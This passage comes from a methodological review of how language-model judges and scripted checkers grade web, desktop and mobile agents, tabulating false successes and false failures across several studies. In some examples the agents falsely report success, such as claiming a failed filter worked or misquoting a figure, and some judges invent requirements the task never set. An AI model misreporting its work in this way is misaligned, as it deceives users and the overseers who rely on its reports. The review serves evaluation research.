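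The reviewer found real checking in only six of the 81 runs, so a rule that always answered "no" would have agreed on 75, or 93%. Kappa was 0.29. The paper reports 12 false alarms and two misses, which is enough to fill in the other counts:

| | Rule: checked | Rule: did not check | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer: checked | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Reviewer: did not check | 12 | 63 | 75 |

Only a quarter of the runs that the rule marked as including checks actually included any. Its recall of 67% is based on six runs, so the 95% interval is 30% to 90%. The false alarms occur because the rule also counts repeated calculations as checks when an agent is stuck in a loop.

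The labels are weak, however, because the reviewer chose which runs to read partly by looking at the rule's output, and could see the automatic labels throughout. Adeniji and colleagues therefore asked two more people to label 40 randomly chosen runs blind. The rule's kappa with them was 0.28 and −0.18, and their kappa with each other was only 0.29. Much of the disagreement may come from how hard the behaviour is to recognise. By contrast, the rule for correct final answers matched the first reviewer on 67 of 67 runs, though the reviewer could see the automatic labels for all of them. The two blind annotators also agreed with that rule every time, which is much better evidence because they couldn't see its labels.

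A second judge in the study by Ma and colleagues has the same problem with the classes reversed. It checks whether the simulated user in each conversation behaved plausibly, and it agreed with a human annotator on 77 of 100 runs. The annotator passed 90 runs, and the judge flagged only four of the ten that the annotator failed. Its kappa was 0.14.

### The minimum for reuse

A paper can report what readers need to reuse a judge in a few lines. The four counts (true successes, false successes, false failures and true failures) are the most important, with undecided runs listed separately. Readers can calculate every metric in the table for a pass-or-fail judge from these counts, and can more easily find errors in the published figures. In one of the test sets used by Sun and colleagues, the published false-success rate for an automatically generated verifier is 16.9%, but its published precision,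 recall and accuracy together imply about 19.5%. Readers could tell which figure is wrong if they had the counts.

Readers also need to know how the researchers chose the runs. If they sampled accepted and rejected runs separately, readers need the acceptance rate as well as the counts. *CUARewardBench* balances successes and failures, and its best single judge has a precision of 83%. For an agent that succeeds 26% of the time, like the weakest in its pool, the same error rates would give a precision of 62%. The benchmark also leaves out tasks that no agent solved, tasks that nearly all agents solved, and runs of 25 steps or more, so reweighting its results cannot show how the judge would do on those.

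The last item is a breakdown of the counts by agent. Ma and colleagues name the five configurations behind their 100 runs, so a reader can see that the labels cover only fairly strong agents. *CUA-Universe* uses its judge to score six models, with averages from 0.19 to 0.77. Its audit of 960 runs has no breakdown by agent, so a reader cannot tell whether the 4.6% and 1.2% figures apply to the weakest model, the strongest or neither.

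## Judges and rule-based checkers compared with expert labels on web tasks

In April 2025, Lù and colleagues scored twelve language-model judges and the benchmarks' own rule-based checkers against the same expert labels. Four agents, built on GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3.3 and Qwen2.5-VL, produced 1,302 runs on tasks from five web benchmarks. The 89.3% agreement between annotators comes only from the GPT-4o agent's runs on WebArena. The researchers kept 196 runs for development and used the other 1,106 for the comparison.

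No judge reached 70% precision, and their recall ranged from about 72% to 90%. The rule-based checkers had 83.8% precision but only 55.9% recall. The published success rates imply that 295 of the 1,106 runs succeeded, so the counts behind these percentages can be calculated.

| Grader | Precision | Recall | False successes (811 failed runs) | False failures (295 successful runs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
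| GPT-4o judge | 69.8% | 83.1% | 106 | 50 |
| Qwen2.5-VL judge | 64.3% | 89.8% | 147 | 30 |
| Two-stage judge from Pan and colleagues, on GPT-4o | 67.7% | 71.9% | 101 | 83 |
| NNetNav judge, which rates a text summary of the run | 52.5% | 82.4% | 220 | 52 |
| Rule-based checkers | 83.8% | 55.9% | 32 | 130 |

Precision and recall have the same numerator, the successful runs that the judge passed, so a judge whose precision is lower than its recall makes more false successes than false failures. This was true of all twelve judges, while the checkers made more false failures.

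The GPT-4o judge made 156 errors and the rule-based checkers made 162, so both agreed with the experts on 85–86% of runs. But two thirds of the judge's errors were false successes, while four fifths of the checkers' errors were false failures. As a result, the success rate for these runs is 32% by the judge's labels and 18% by the checkers', compared with 27% by the experts'.

The best judge had 106 false successes, wrongly passing about 10% of all runs and 13% of the failed ones.

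### Results by benchmark

The totals don't show the large differences between the five benchmarks. VisualWebArena resembles WebArena but has tasks that depend on images. AssistantBench tests agents on live websites. WorkArena and its harder successor, WorkArena++, use ServiceNow, a platform for office workflows.

| Benchmark | Runs | Successes | GPT-4o judge: false successes / false failures | Checker: false successes / false failures |
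|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 310 | 119 | 45 / 13 | 17 / 55 |
| VisualWebArena | 276 | 79 | 40 / 11 | 8 / 33 |
| AssistantBench | 108 | 8 | 2 / 1 | 3 / 7 |
| WorkArena | 64 | 37 | 2 / 2 | 0 / 3 |
| WorkArena++ | 348 | 52 | 17 / 23 | 4 / 32 |

The judge had a precision of 63.0% on both VisualWebArena and WorkArena++, but its error rates differed. On VisualWebArena, it passed 20% of the failed runs and rejected 14% of the successful ones. On WorkArena++, it passed 6% of the failed runs and rejected 44% of the successful ones. The precision figures match only because successful runs were half as common on WorkArena++. Even in 2025, this judge made more false failures than false successes on WorkArena++, one of the five benchmarks.

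The checkers varied too. WorkArena's checker missed 3 of 37 successes, while WorkArena++'s missed 32 of 52.

### How the errors happened

Lù and colleagues read through the errors of a GPT-4o judge and describe four causes of false success, though they don't say how common each one is.

One cause of false successes is a mismatch between the agent's account and the screen. In one task, a user asked for the product page of the item in the second row and second column. The agent opened the second item in the first row but wrote that it was the right one. The judge had no screenshot to check this against and accepted the agent's description.

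Misleading reasoning can have the same effect at the end of a longer task. In a WorkArena++ run, an agent tried several times to filter a list by a unique ID. It never succeeded but eventually wrote that it had, and the judge repeated the claim in its explanation.

The judge can also miss a detail of the instruction, as with the agent that put the cereal in the cart but never bought it, or misread what an action does. In one task, a user asked for the minimum driving time between an animal shelter and a park in Pittsburgh. The agent found the time but then used the action that reports a task as infeasible instead of the one that sends an answer. The judge noted that the travel time was on the screen and passed the run. The judge had a screenshot, so more visual evidence wouldn't necessarily have helped.

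False failures by the checkers often have a simpler cause. In the "Acadia National Park" case, the checker required an exact match and rejected the agent's full sentence, which a person or a language model would have accepted.

Lù and colleagues made precision their main metric because they expected false successes to do more harm than false failures in training. They also conclude from the low precision that judges are not yet a reliable way to assess what agents can do, but precision is a poor guide to that. Although the checkers had much higher precision than the GPT-4o judge, they underestimated the agents' overall success rate by nine percentage points, while the judge overestimated it by five.

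### The 2026 re-test

Newer judges have a very different balance of errors. In *To Jev or Not to Jev*, Subramanian (2026) re-tested 292 of these runs in a wider study of decision models, which answer a yes-or-no question with a probability and generate no text. The study compared these models with four settings of ordinary generative models. Experts judged 92 of the 292 runs (32%) successful.

| Judge | Precision | Recall | False successes (200 failed runs) | False failures (92 successful runs) |
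|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 88.9% | 34.8% | 4 | 60 |
| GPT-5.6, no reasoning | 77.3% | 63.0% | 17 | 34 |
| GPT-5.6, with reasoning | 81.1% | 65.2% | 14 | 32 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, with reasoning | 89.3% | 54.3% | 6 | 42 |
| Kev-4B, a small decision model | 65.3% | 88.0% | 43 | 11 |

All four generative judges made more false failures than false successes, so a developer who used them to measure an agent would now underestimate its success rate. Opus 5.5 wrongly passed only 3% of the failed runs, compared with 13% for the GPT-4o judge in 2025, but wrongly rejected 46% of the successful ones. Its verdicts would have given a success rate of 19% instead of 32%. All four judges have precision well above 70%, which is a clear improvement by the standard of Lù and colleagues.

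The sample is small, but chance doesn't explain the difference in recall. GPT-5.6 with reasoning had the highest recall of the four, with a 95% interval of about 55% to 74%. The GPT-4o judge's recall was 83%, which is above that interval.

The choice of runs doesn't explain it either. The re-test used 100 runs from WebArena, 92 from VisualWebArena and 100 labeled WorkArena. The original set has only 72 WorkArena runs, so some of the 100 must be from WorkArena++, where the GPT-4o judge was already strict. If the re-test drew from WorkArena and WorkArena++ in proportion to their size, the GPT-4o judge's 2025 results on the same mix would be 69% precision and 84% recall, almost exactly its overall figures.

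The inputs are a more serious problem for the comparison. Subramanian gave the judges no screenshots, cut the agent's reasoning at each step to 400 characters and cut the text of the final page to 12,000 characters. The missing screenshots alone can't account for the change, because the GPT-4o judge in the tables above also worked from the text of the final page. But the cuts could have removed the evidence that a task was complete, which might lead a careful judge to reject the run. The output format changed too. The 2025 judges wrote out their reasoning and then chose "successful" or "unsuccessful", whereas the newer ones gave only a probability of success, which Subramanian counted as a pass if it was 0.5 or more.

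The decision models help separate these explanations because they received the same shortened runs. Seven of the 14 made more false successes than false failures. Kev-4B, for example, passed 81 of the 92 successful runs, so the shortened text didn't force judges to reject them.

Stricter judges are not necessarily better at telling successes from failures. The study also reports AUROC, the probability that a judge scores a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, which does not depend on any threshold. Haiku 5.5 scored 0.874 and Kev-4B 0.887, a difference that is not statistically significant, even though one rejected 65% of the successes and the other 12%. Opus 5.5 did better, at 0.933. Much of the difference in whether these judges lean towards false successes or false failures therefore comes from where the 0.5 threshold falls on each model's scale.

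The re-test shows only that the more common error changed from false success to false failure for these four generative judges under these conditions. Newer models are probably part of the reason, since Rosset and colleagues also saw fewer false successes and more false failures when they put a newer model into two older judges without changing the prompts. Measuring how much of the change in the re-test comes from the models would require running GPT-4o on the shortened inputs, or the newer models with the 2025 prompt and inputs.

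### A perfect judge scored against a checker

These comparisons assume that the expert labels are correct. Many other evaluations use a rule-based checker as the reference, and the checker errors that Lù and colleagues found show how misleading that can be.

Suppose a perfect judge graded the 1,106 runs. It would pass the 295 successes and nothing else. A researcher who scored it against the checkers would find that they had passed only 165 of those runs, and would count the other 130 as false successes:

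measured precision = 165 / 295 = 55.9%

If a researcher scored a perfect judge against the checkers' labels, its measured precision would equal the checkers' recall. Its measured recall would equal the checkers' precision, 165/197 = 83.8%, because the judge would reject the 32 failed runs that the checkers passed. The researcher would also calculate a false-success rate of 14%, because the judge would pass 130 of the 909 runs the checkers rejected. That is slightly worse than the GPT-4o judge's real rate of 13%.

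For an imperfect judge whose errors are unrelated to the checker's, the general formula is:

measured precision = precision × checker's recall + (1 − precision) × checker's FPR

The GPT-4o judge's precision would appear to be about 40% instead of 70%. Its measured precision will be higher if the judge and the checker tend to make the same mistakes, and a judge that made exactly the same errors as the checker would have a measured precision of 100%.

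Pan and colleagues measured their judges against WebArena's checker in 2024. That checker missed 46% of the successes in the runs that Lù and colleagues later collected, so the judge was probably right in some of the 2024 study's disagreements.

### Valid solutions that scripts rejected

An audit of a desktop benchmark shows the same effect with real judges. In *Agentic Reward Modeling*, Cui, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 361 tasks from OSWorld-Verified, each with its own checking script. The scripts passed 55.9% of the runs (about 202). The researchers read all of these and found no false successes.

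Two annotators then read the runs that the scripts had failed. One found 37 that had succeeded and the other found 35. The researchers relabeled only the 34 on which both agreed. This brings the number of successes to about 236 and puts the scripts' recall at about 86%. A perfect judge graded against the scripts could therefore reach a precision of at most about 86%.

The paper gives three examples of wrongly rejected runs:

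- A user wanted Chrome's language changed to Korean, and the agent did it with shell commands instead of the browser's menus.
- A user wanted a photo renamed after the mountain in it. The agent chose "Mount Huashan.jpg", but the script accepted only a few names, such as "Mount Hua.jpg".
- A user wanted a new column in a table that filled columns A and B. The agent put it in column D, and the script checked only column C.

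The first two seem like clear false failures. The third is more debatable, because the agent left an empty column in the middle of the table and some users would have to fix it. The annotators also knew that the scripts had failed every run in this part of the audit, which may have encouraged them to look for reasons to overturn the verdicts. Still, they worked separately and chose almost the same runs.

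Cui and colleagues built a judge called VAGEN, which can look back through screenshots and inspect the machine after the run. Its precision was 79.2% against the scripts' labels and 94.0% against the corrected labels. The number of apparent false successes fell from about 50 to about 14, so the scripts had mislabeled most of them. VAGEN's recall rose only slightly, from 94.4% to 95.2%.

The effect was greater with a weaker agent, UI-TARS-1.5-7B. VAGEN's precision on its runs was 61.9% against the scripts and 88.5% against the corrected labels. The scripts passed only about 81 of this agent's runs, and the published rates imply that they wrongly rejected another 20 to 30. That is slightly fewer than for the stronger agent, but a much larger share of the successes. VAGEN's corrected precision differs by less than six points between the two agents, although the scripts make it look far less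 precise on the weaker one.

Incorrect labels can also make differences between judges look smaller. Measured against the scripts' labels, VAGEN was 5.3 points more precise on the stronger agent's runs than DigiRL, a simple judge that sees only the final screenshot. Measured against the corrected labels, the gap was 8.3 points.

### A second reading of expert labels

Expert labels avoid the problem of rigid matching, but experts can miss an agent's mistakes. In the recheck mentioned earlier, an expert working with Rosset and colleagues rejected eight of the 30 labelled successes from *AgentRewardBench*. In one, the user wanted the item whose picture was a desktop screenshot, but the agent opened a listing with a phone screenshot.

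Eight out of 30 is 27%, with a 95% interval of about 14% to 44%. The sample included only runs that the agent ended before reaching the step limit, which make up 312 of the 356 labelled successes in the full set. One person judged the runs using different guidelines, so some of the eight may be disagreements about what counts as success.

Even so, errors of this size would matter for both the 2025 results and the re-test. If 27% of the labelled successes were really failures, and the GPT-4o judge passed them as often as it passed the real successes, its precision would be about 51% instead of 70%.

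Wrong labels could instead make the newer judges look worse than they are. At the same rate, about 25 of the 92 labelled successes in the re-test would be failures. In the extreme case where GPT-5.6 with reasoning had correctly rejected all 25, its false failures would drop from 32 to 7, fewer than its 14 false successes. Opus 5.5 would still have about 17 false failures and 6 false successes. The newer judges may therefore seem strict partly because they notice flaws that the annotators missed. New annotators could check this with little effort by reading the labelled successes that these judges rejected, mixed with some that the judges passed.

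### When annotators see the judge's reasons

Rosset and colleagues did something similar with the 106 web-agent runs described earlier, except that their annotators saw the judge's verdict partway through. The runs came from Fara-7B, a small computer-use agent, and two external annotators labelled each one in two stages. In the first, they saw the task, the run and a list of unscored criteria written by the researchers' judge, the Universal Verifier. In the second, they saw the judge's verdict and scores and said whether they agreed.

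After seeing the judge's output, annotators changed 34 of their outcome verdicts (16.6%). They changed 31 from success to failure and two to success, all in agreement with the judge. Only one change moved away from the judge's verdict.

The judge's measured error rates improved a great deal, although its own verdicts stayed the same:

| Measured against | False-failure rate | False-success rate | Cohen's kappa |
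|---|---|---|---|
| Labels from before annotators saw the verdict | 62% | 5% | 0.39 |
| Labels from after they saw it | 35% | 4% | 0.63 |

These rates are consistent with about 30 labelled successes in the first stage and 17 in the second. The judge passed about 11 in each stage. Its false failures fell from about 19 to 6 because annotators had relabelled the others as failures.

The paper's main results, including the kappa of 0.58 given earlier, use the second set of labels. That kappa looked similar to the annotators' agreement with one another, but with the first set, the judge's kappa is 0.39, compared with 0.57 between annotators. The claim that the judge agrees with people as well as they agree with each other therefore depends on showing them its verdict first. The second set also puts competing judges at a disadvantage, because this judge influenced the labels used to score them.

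Whether the second set is more accurate depends on why the annotators changed their minds. Some changes were clearly corrections. One annotator had passed a run in which the agent found a list of neighbourhood maps but never gave it to the user. In another run, the user wanted the cheapest certified used Porsche 911 that met several conditions, and the judge pointed out a cheaper one in the filtered results than the agent had chosen. Anyone can check these facts in the run, regardless of who pointed them out.

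Other changes look more like a new standard for success. The same annotator first accepted a list of services at a UPS location because they sounded like normal UPS services, then rejected it because no screenshot showed them. In a house-cleaning task, the annotator had assumed that a provider offered weekly visits because the agent selected a weekly filter on one site. The judge's explanation was that nothing confirmed this for the recommended provider. If the services and weekly visits were available, the user got a correct answer with too little evidence. Whether that is a failure depends on how success is defined, and the judge's explanation seems to have moved the annotator towards a stricter definition.

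Anchoring, the tendency to shift towards an opinion one has just seen, is also a real risk. The second stage asked annotators to agree or disagree with the judge's verdict after seeing its detailed reasons, and 33 of the 34 changes went towards that verdict. This is weaker evidence of anchoring than it looks, because annotators who already agreed with the judge had little reason to switch. Annotators also didn't simply defer to the judge, whose verdict differed from the combined human label on about 22 runs in the first stage and still differed on about 10 in the second.

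Agreement between annotators doesn't show whether the judge's output helped them correct mistakes or anchored them to its verdicts, because either effect could move two annotators in the same direction. They disagreed on 21 runs before seeing the output and on 18 afterwards. Their kappa fell slightly, from 0.57 to 0.53, probably because successes had become rarer.

As a control, researchers could show some annotators equally detailed arguments for the opposite verdict and see how often they switched. They could also show annotators the relevant screenshots without any verdict. I suspect most of the 31 changes to failure were reasonable, because a missed flaw is easy to confirm once someone has pointed it out. But with only a few published examples, it is safer to put this judge's false-failure rate between 35% and 62% than to choose the lower figure.

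## How the judge's model, instructions and evidence change its errors

The 2026 re-test on web tasks changed the judge's model, prompt and inputs together, so it couldn't show which of them had made the judges stricter. Rosset and colleagues changed only the model. They ran two older judges, the *WebVoyager* judge and WebJudge, on GPT-5.2 with their original prompts and screenshot selection. They scored the verdicts on CUAVerifierBench, which has an internal set of 140 runs labelled by the team's own experts and the external set of 106 runs discussed above. The Fara-7B agent produced all the runs in both sets.

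| Judge | Model | Internal set: FPR / FNR | J | External set: FPR / FNR | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *WebVoyager* judge | GPT-4o | 45% / 24% | 0.31 | 60% / 12% | 0.28 |
| *WebVoyager* judge | GPT-5.2 | 10% / 44% | 0.46 | 28% / 18% | 0.54 |
| WebJudge | o4-mini | 22% / 33% | 0.45 | 40% / 12% | 0.48 |
| WebJudge | GPT-5.2 | 7% / 57% | 0.36 | 26% / 29% | 0.45 |
| Universal Verifier | GPT-5.2 | 1% / 32% | 0.67 | 8% / 31% | 0.61 |

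The published rates are consistent with 81 successes and 59 failures in the internal set. Switching the *WebVoyager* judge to GPT-5.2 with the same prompt reduced its false successes on this set from about 27 to 6 but raised its false failures from about 19 to 36. Its agreement with the labels hardly changed (67% before and 70% after), but its judged success rate fell from about 64% to 36%. The true rate was 58%, so the judge overestimated the agent's success with the earlier model and underestimated it with GPT-5.2.

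The external set confirms the drop in false successes but not the rise in false failures. False successes fell from about 53 to 25 of the 89 failed runs. The false-failure rate rose from 12% to 18%, but this is a difference of one run because the set has only 17 successful runs.

It is less clear whether the newer model also made the judges better at telling success from failure. J rose for the *WebVoyager* judge on both sets and fell for WebJudge on both, but the sets are too small for differences of that size to be conclusive. Sun and colleagues also found that a stronger model can make a judge worse. When they replaced Gemini 3 Flash with Gemini 3.1 Pro in two checklist-style judges, balanced accuracy on 284 hard runs fell by 4.1 and 2.1 percentage points.

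### How the Universal Verifier works

The last row of the table is the judge that Rosset and colleagues built themselves. It splits the work into several steps:

1. A model writes a rubric, a list of separate scored criteria, from the task alone. In early versions, one call both wrote and scored the rubric, and the criteria tended to fit whatever the agent had done.
2. A model scores the criteria a first time from the agent's recorded actions, without screenshots.
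3. A model rates how relevant each screenshot is to each criterion, and the system keeps the most relevant few for every criterion.
4. A model extracts evidence from those screenshots and rescores the rubric. If a screenshot contradicts the agent, the screenshot takes precedence. In one run, the agent had opened a paper that reported a 2.8% improvement and told the user it was 6.2%.
5. A separate check looks for side effects the user didn't ask for. One agent put a car part in the shopping cart when the user only wanted to compare shipping costs.
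6. A final call decides whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. This gives the pass or fail.

The rubric score separately measures how well the agent worked. An agent that reaches the right product but meets a login wall can get full marks on the rubric and still fail the task. Grading a run with 47 screenshots takes more than 60 model calls.

On the internal set, this judge makes fewer false successes and fewer false failures than either older judge running on the same model. Greater strictness alone could not explain this, because it would add false failures. Its kappa is also higher, at 0.64 compared with 0.43 for the *WebVoyager* judge and 0.33 for WebJudge.

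The results on the external set are less decisive. The Universal Verifier made about 7 false successes and 5 false failures, while the *WebVoyager* judge on GPT-5.2 made about 25 and 3. The Universal Verifier's J was only slightly higher (0.61 to 0.54). Its lead in kappa was much larger (0.58 to 0.36), mainly because 84% of these runs failed, which gives the stricter judge a higher kappa relative to the other. On a balanced set kappa equals J, so the lead in kappa would also be only 0.07.

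Both sets also favour the Universal Verifier for reasons unrelated to its steps. Its designer spent three weeks and 32 experiments improving it against the internal labels, so the 1% false-success rate is a result on development data. On the external set, annotators saw its verdicts before giving their final labels. Against their earlier labels, its J is only 0.33. Rosset and colleagues don't report how the older judges do against those earlier labels, so the Universal Verifier's lead on the external set without this influence is unknown.

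### How much of the gain comes from the model

Rosset and colleagues' tests of the Universal Verifier with other models only partly support their conclusion that its gains are "architectural rather than model-driven". With GPT-4o, it wrongly passed 36% of the failed runs in the internal set and wrongly rejected 12% of the successes, for a J of 0.52. With GPT-5.2 in the same test, it wrongly passed none of the failed runs and wrongly rejected 28% of the successes, for a J of 0.72.

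The new design raises J by a little over 0.2 on either model, and moving from GPT-4o to GPT-5.2 raises it by 0.15 to 0.2 with either design. The false-success rate fell to near zero only when both changes were combined. The older judge on GPT-5.2 still passed 10% of failures, and the new design on GPT-4o passed more than a third.

GPT-4o's leniency seems to come from how it reads the evidence. Its false-success rate was still 34% when it scored runs with rubrics written by GPT-5.2.

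Among more recent models, the choice of model mostly affects how strict the judge is. OpenAI's o3 and four versions of GPT-5 all had a J between 0.68 and 0.74 in this pipeline, but their false-success rates ranged from 0% to 17%. Newer models weren't always stricter. GPT-5.4, the newest, passed 7% of failures, and GPT-5.1 passed more than the older GPT-5.

### Opposite errors on the same mobile runs

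Wang and colleagues ran a larger comparison on phone tasks using their benchmark, MobileJudgeBench, which has 931 runs by four agents in 59 Android apps. Two to four people labelled each run, and 53% of the runs succeeded. They tested 30 judges by pairing each of six judging methods with each of five models. Five of the methods came from earlier benchmarks, and the sixth is a simple baseline that gives the model the task, the list of actions and up to 48 evenly spaced screenshots.

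Runs that at least four of the five older methods misjudged help identify errors that don't depend on the method. With GPT-5-mini, there were 48 such runs, 30 of them false failures and 18 false successes. With Qwen2.5-VL-72B, an open-weight model, there were 78, 7 of them false failures and 71 false successes.

GPT-5-mini's false failures mostly came from missing or misreading signs of success:

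- In 12 cases, the judges relied too much on the last screenshot. One agent created the folder the user wanted and then moved to another screen, so the folder no longer showed.
- In nine, they didn't recognise a valid end state. A user had asked the agent to start a chat, and the judges wanted to see a sent message.
- In seven, the screen never showed the change, as when an agent added songs to a queue without opening the queue.
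- In the last two, nothing on the screen confirmed a step that the agent could not undo.

Qwen's false successes came from checking too little. In 27 cases the judges ignored a condition in the task, for example by accepting any parking lot when the user wanted the nearest. In another 27 they accepted partial work, including a note that the agent had typed but not saved. In the other 17 they accepted screens that only looked like the right result.

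Qwen made 17 of GPT-5-mini's 18 false-success errors, and many more that GPT-5-mini did not make.

These counts cover only the most stubborn errors and leave out the simple baseline. The published precision and recall of each judge give approximate totals for all 931 runs:

| Method | What the judge receives | GPT-5-mini: false successes / false failures | Qwen: false successes / false failures |
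|---|---|---|---|
| Simple baseline | Actions and up to 48 screenshots | 62 / 24 | 96 / 37 |
| SPA-Bench | All screenshots, with actions marked on them | 65 / 22 | 176 / 9 |
| AndroidArena | Actions and screen elements as text | 54 / 56 | 100 / 43 |
| Judge from Lù and colleagues | Last screenshot, its elements and a summary of the steps | 38 / 122 | 118 / 23 |
| A3, essential states | Screenshots, checked against a list of subgoals | 26 / 178 | 98 / 88 |
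| A3, final state | Last screenshot and its elements | 32 / 187 | 88 / 84 |

Qwen was lenient with every method, and its lowest count of false successes (88) was above GPT-5-mini's highest (65). GPT-5-mini's strictness depended much more on the method, with false failures ranging from 22 to 187. With the simple baseline and the SPA-Bench method, it made more false successes than false failures. GPT-5-mini is therefore a conservative judge only with some methods, mainly those that show it little of the run or require it to confirm a list of subgoals.

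### Simple and elaborate judges

MobileJudgeBench found that more complex judging methods rarely helped. It compared the simple baseline with each of the five older methods on each of the five models. The baseline was significantly more accurate in 15 of these 25 comparisons and significantly less accurate in none. With GPT-5-mini, the baseline was as accurate as the SPA-Bench method and used about a sixth as many tokens.

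WebJudge running on GPT-5-mini reached 87.6% accuracy, compared with 90.8% for the baseline, and used 20 times as many tokens. Its published precision and accuracy imply about 35 false successes and 81 false failures, while the baseline made 62 and 24. WebJudge's extra steps made it stricter, which removed about 27 false successes but added about 57 false failures. A developer who needs few false successes might still prefer it.

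Wang and colleagues conclude that, among competitive methods, a better model improves accuracy more than an elaborate prompt does. With all methods included, the choice of method explains 49% of the variation in accuracy and the choice of model explains 21%. Without the two A3 methods, which were the weakest, method explains 11% and model explains 49%. Because the researchers removed those two after seeing the results, this shows only that the model matters more once a developer has ruled out poor methods.

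This finding is compatible with the one from Rosset's team, most of whom work at Microsoft, because neither group tested the other's best judge and the runs differ in length. Only 12 of the 931 mobile runs had more than 48 screenshots, so the baseline could show the model nearly all the screenshots in one call per run. Selecting screenshots, as the Universal Verifier does, should help most on runs too long to fit in one call.

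Some of the Universal Verifier's lead over the older judges may come from a closer match to the annotators' definition of success rather than from better architecture. Its prompts run to about 2,000 lines and contain detailed rules about what counts as success, and the internal annotators followed guidelines based on the same principles. The older judges were not given these rules. The mobile baseline may have a similar advantage, because Wang and colleagues wrote its prompt and also organised the annotation. Giving the older judges the Universal Verifier's definition of success, and changing nothing else, would show how much of the lead comes from the definition.

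### Accepting partial evidence and inventing requirements

Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, studied the narrower decision of whether an agent's output meets one written requirement. They collected 2,458 pairs of outputs and requirements from research reports and coding runs, and had people label each pair. They then read through the mistakes of leading models and found two main kinds.

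The first is to accept partial evidence. One requirement was a table row with a study's title, its statistical test and its findings on industry diversification. The judge accepted a row with the market, the period and the main conclusion instead.

A judge can also invent a requirement, which usually leads to a false failure, whereas accepting partial evidence leads to false successes. In one case, a judge rejected an answer that correctly described a filter for code that matches public sources, because the answer had not called the filter a necessary measure.

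Rosset and colleagues had encountered the same problem while writing rubrics that required more than the task asked for. One task was to find a concert on Eventbrite and songs by its performers on Spotify. An early rubric also required ticket information and links to both sites, and the agent failed with five points out of nine. Under a rubric limited to the request, the agent scored five out of six and passed.

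Changing a judge's instructions can correct some of its errors. Rosset and colleagues let an AI research agent edit the Universal Verifier's prompts, and one edit fixed at least ten false failures. It added an instruction to ask whether a reasonable user would find the output useful, and a list of flaws too small to matter. Rosset and colleagues discarded any edit that raised the false-success rate, so the verifier's low rate partly reflects that choice. Smaller improvements are hard to detect, because kappa ranged from 0.64 to 0.71 across repeated runs with identical prompts.

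A general instruction to be strict has much less predictable effects. Peng and colleagues told six models to accept an output only if it met the requirement explicitly and completely. With this instruction, balanced accuracy on coding runs rose by 11.8 points for Qwen3.5-27B and fell by 9.2 points for Kimi K2.6. Telling the models to be flexible about wording lowered balanced accuracy for five of the six. These tests used a fifth of the data, which probably included only about 30 unmet coding requirements, so the exact figures are unreliable. The paper also doesn't show how much of each change came from false acceptances and how much from false rejections.

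A model's strictness can also change with the type of work. GPT-5.4 was strict on coding runs, where it often treated optional conditions as mandatory, but permissive on research reports. Claude Opus 4.7 was permissive on coding runs and strict on research reports. Developers can't assume that a judge that is too strict on one kind of task will be too strict on another.

A judge's errors on single requirements also affect its verdicts on successful and failed runs differently. Suppose a task has five requirements, and the judge passes a run only when it has confirmed all five. If it correctly confirms each met requirement 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it will pass about 77% of successful runs. If it wrongly accepts 10% of unmet requirements, it will pass about 8% of runs that miss one requirement, because it must also confirm the other four. Checklists therefore push a judge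 towards false failures, and Sun and colleagues found that their judge's recall fell as the number of mandatory requirements rose.

### More evidence mainly prevents false failures

Wang and colleagues also ran their simple baseline with only the last screenshot, which shows what the rest of the run contributes. The precision and recall they report imply these approximate counts:

| Model | False failures: last screenshot → up to 48 | False successes: last screenshot → up to 48 |
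|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 88 → 24 | 63 → 62 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 59 → 18 | 76 → 67 |
| GLM-4.6V | 61 → 33 | 100 → 108 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 → 69 | 82 → 61 |

False failures fell by a third to nearly three quarters across all four models, but false successes clearly fell only for Claude. This fits the causes described above. A judge that sees the whole run can find where the agent created the folder, but more screenshots won't help a judge that doesn't check whether the parking lot is the nearest.

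However, using more screenshots can reduce accuracy if each one is smaller. With the total number of pixels held constant, accuracy was three to four points lower with 192 small screenshots than with 48 larger ones.

In an earlier, similar test on web tasks, Lù and colleagues gave a GPT-4o mini judge a screenshot of the final page, its accessibility tree (a text outline of the page's elements), both or neither. The counts below are calculated from the published precision and recall on their 1,106 test runs.

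| Final page shown as | Precision | Recall | False successes | False failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 60.7% | 73.9% | 141 | 77 |
| Screenshot | 64.5% | 78.3% | 127 | 64 |
| Accessibility tree | 61.5% | 86.1% | 159 | 41 |
| Both | 62.1% | 81.7% | 147 | 54 |

The tree nearly halved the false failures but slightly increased the false successes. The screenshot reduced both kinds of error, but by smaller amounts. Giving the judge the tree and the screenshot together was no better than giving it the tree alone, so extra evidence isn't always useful, at least to a small model from 2024. Three larger models also had recall three to five points higher with the tree than with the screenshot.

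Neither input shows what the agent saved to disk. Sun and colleagues' judge, VeriCUA, can inspect the machine after the run. It first looks at which apps, folders and databases exist, then writes a rubric. It checks each requirement on the screen or by reading files and stored data, and doesn't accept the agent's report as proof. It passes a run only if it finds direct evidence for every mandatory requirement, and rejects it if two separate checks show that a requirement is unmet. Otherwise it gives no verdict, which the researchers count as a rejection.

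On 74 runs from AndroidWorld, a benchmark of phone tasks, a version of VeriCUA that could only look at the screen passed 19 of the 33 successes and 3 of the 41 failures. With access to files and stored data, VeriCUA passed 29 of the successes and 3 of the failures, and the share of runs on which it reached a verdict rose from 45% to 82%. In this test, the strict rules kept false successes low with or without the extra access, and the access let VeriCUA confirm successes that it couldn't confirm from the screen alone. In one run, it read a music queue from the app's database and confirmed that the songs were in the right order. Two other judges had marked that run as a failure.

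Sun and colleagues compared VeriCUA with the final-screenshot judge and the generated scripts mentioned earlier on three benchmarks. The screenshot judge is a weak baseline, given the results above. The table gives the false-success rates for AndroidWorld, calculated from the published precision, recall and accuracy.

| Judge | AndroidWorld: FPR / recall | OSWorld: FPR / recall | ScienceBoard: FPR / recall |
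|---|---|---|---|
| Final-screenshot judge | 15% / 70% | 28% / 75% | 25% / 60% |
| Generated script | 20% / 85% | 26% / 78% | 22% / 73% |
| VeriCUA | 7% / 88% | 14% / 71% | 5% / 60% |
| Runs VeriCUA left undecided | 18% | 22% | 30% |

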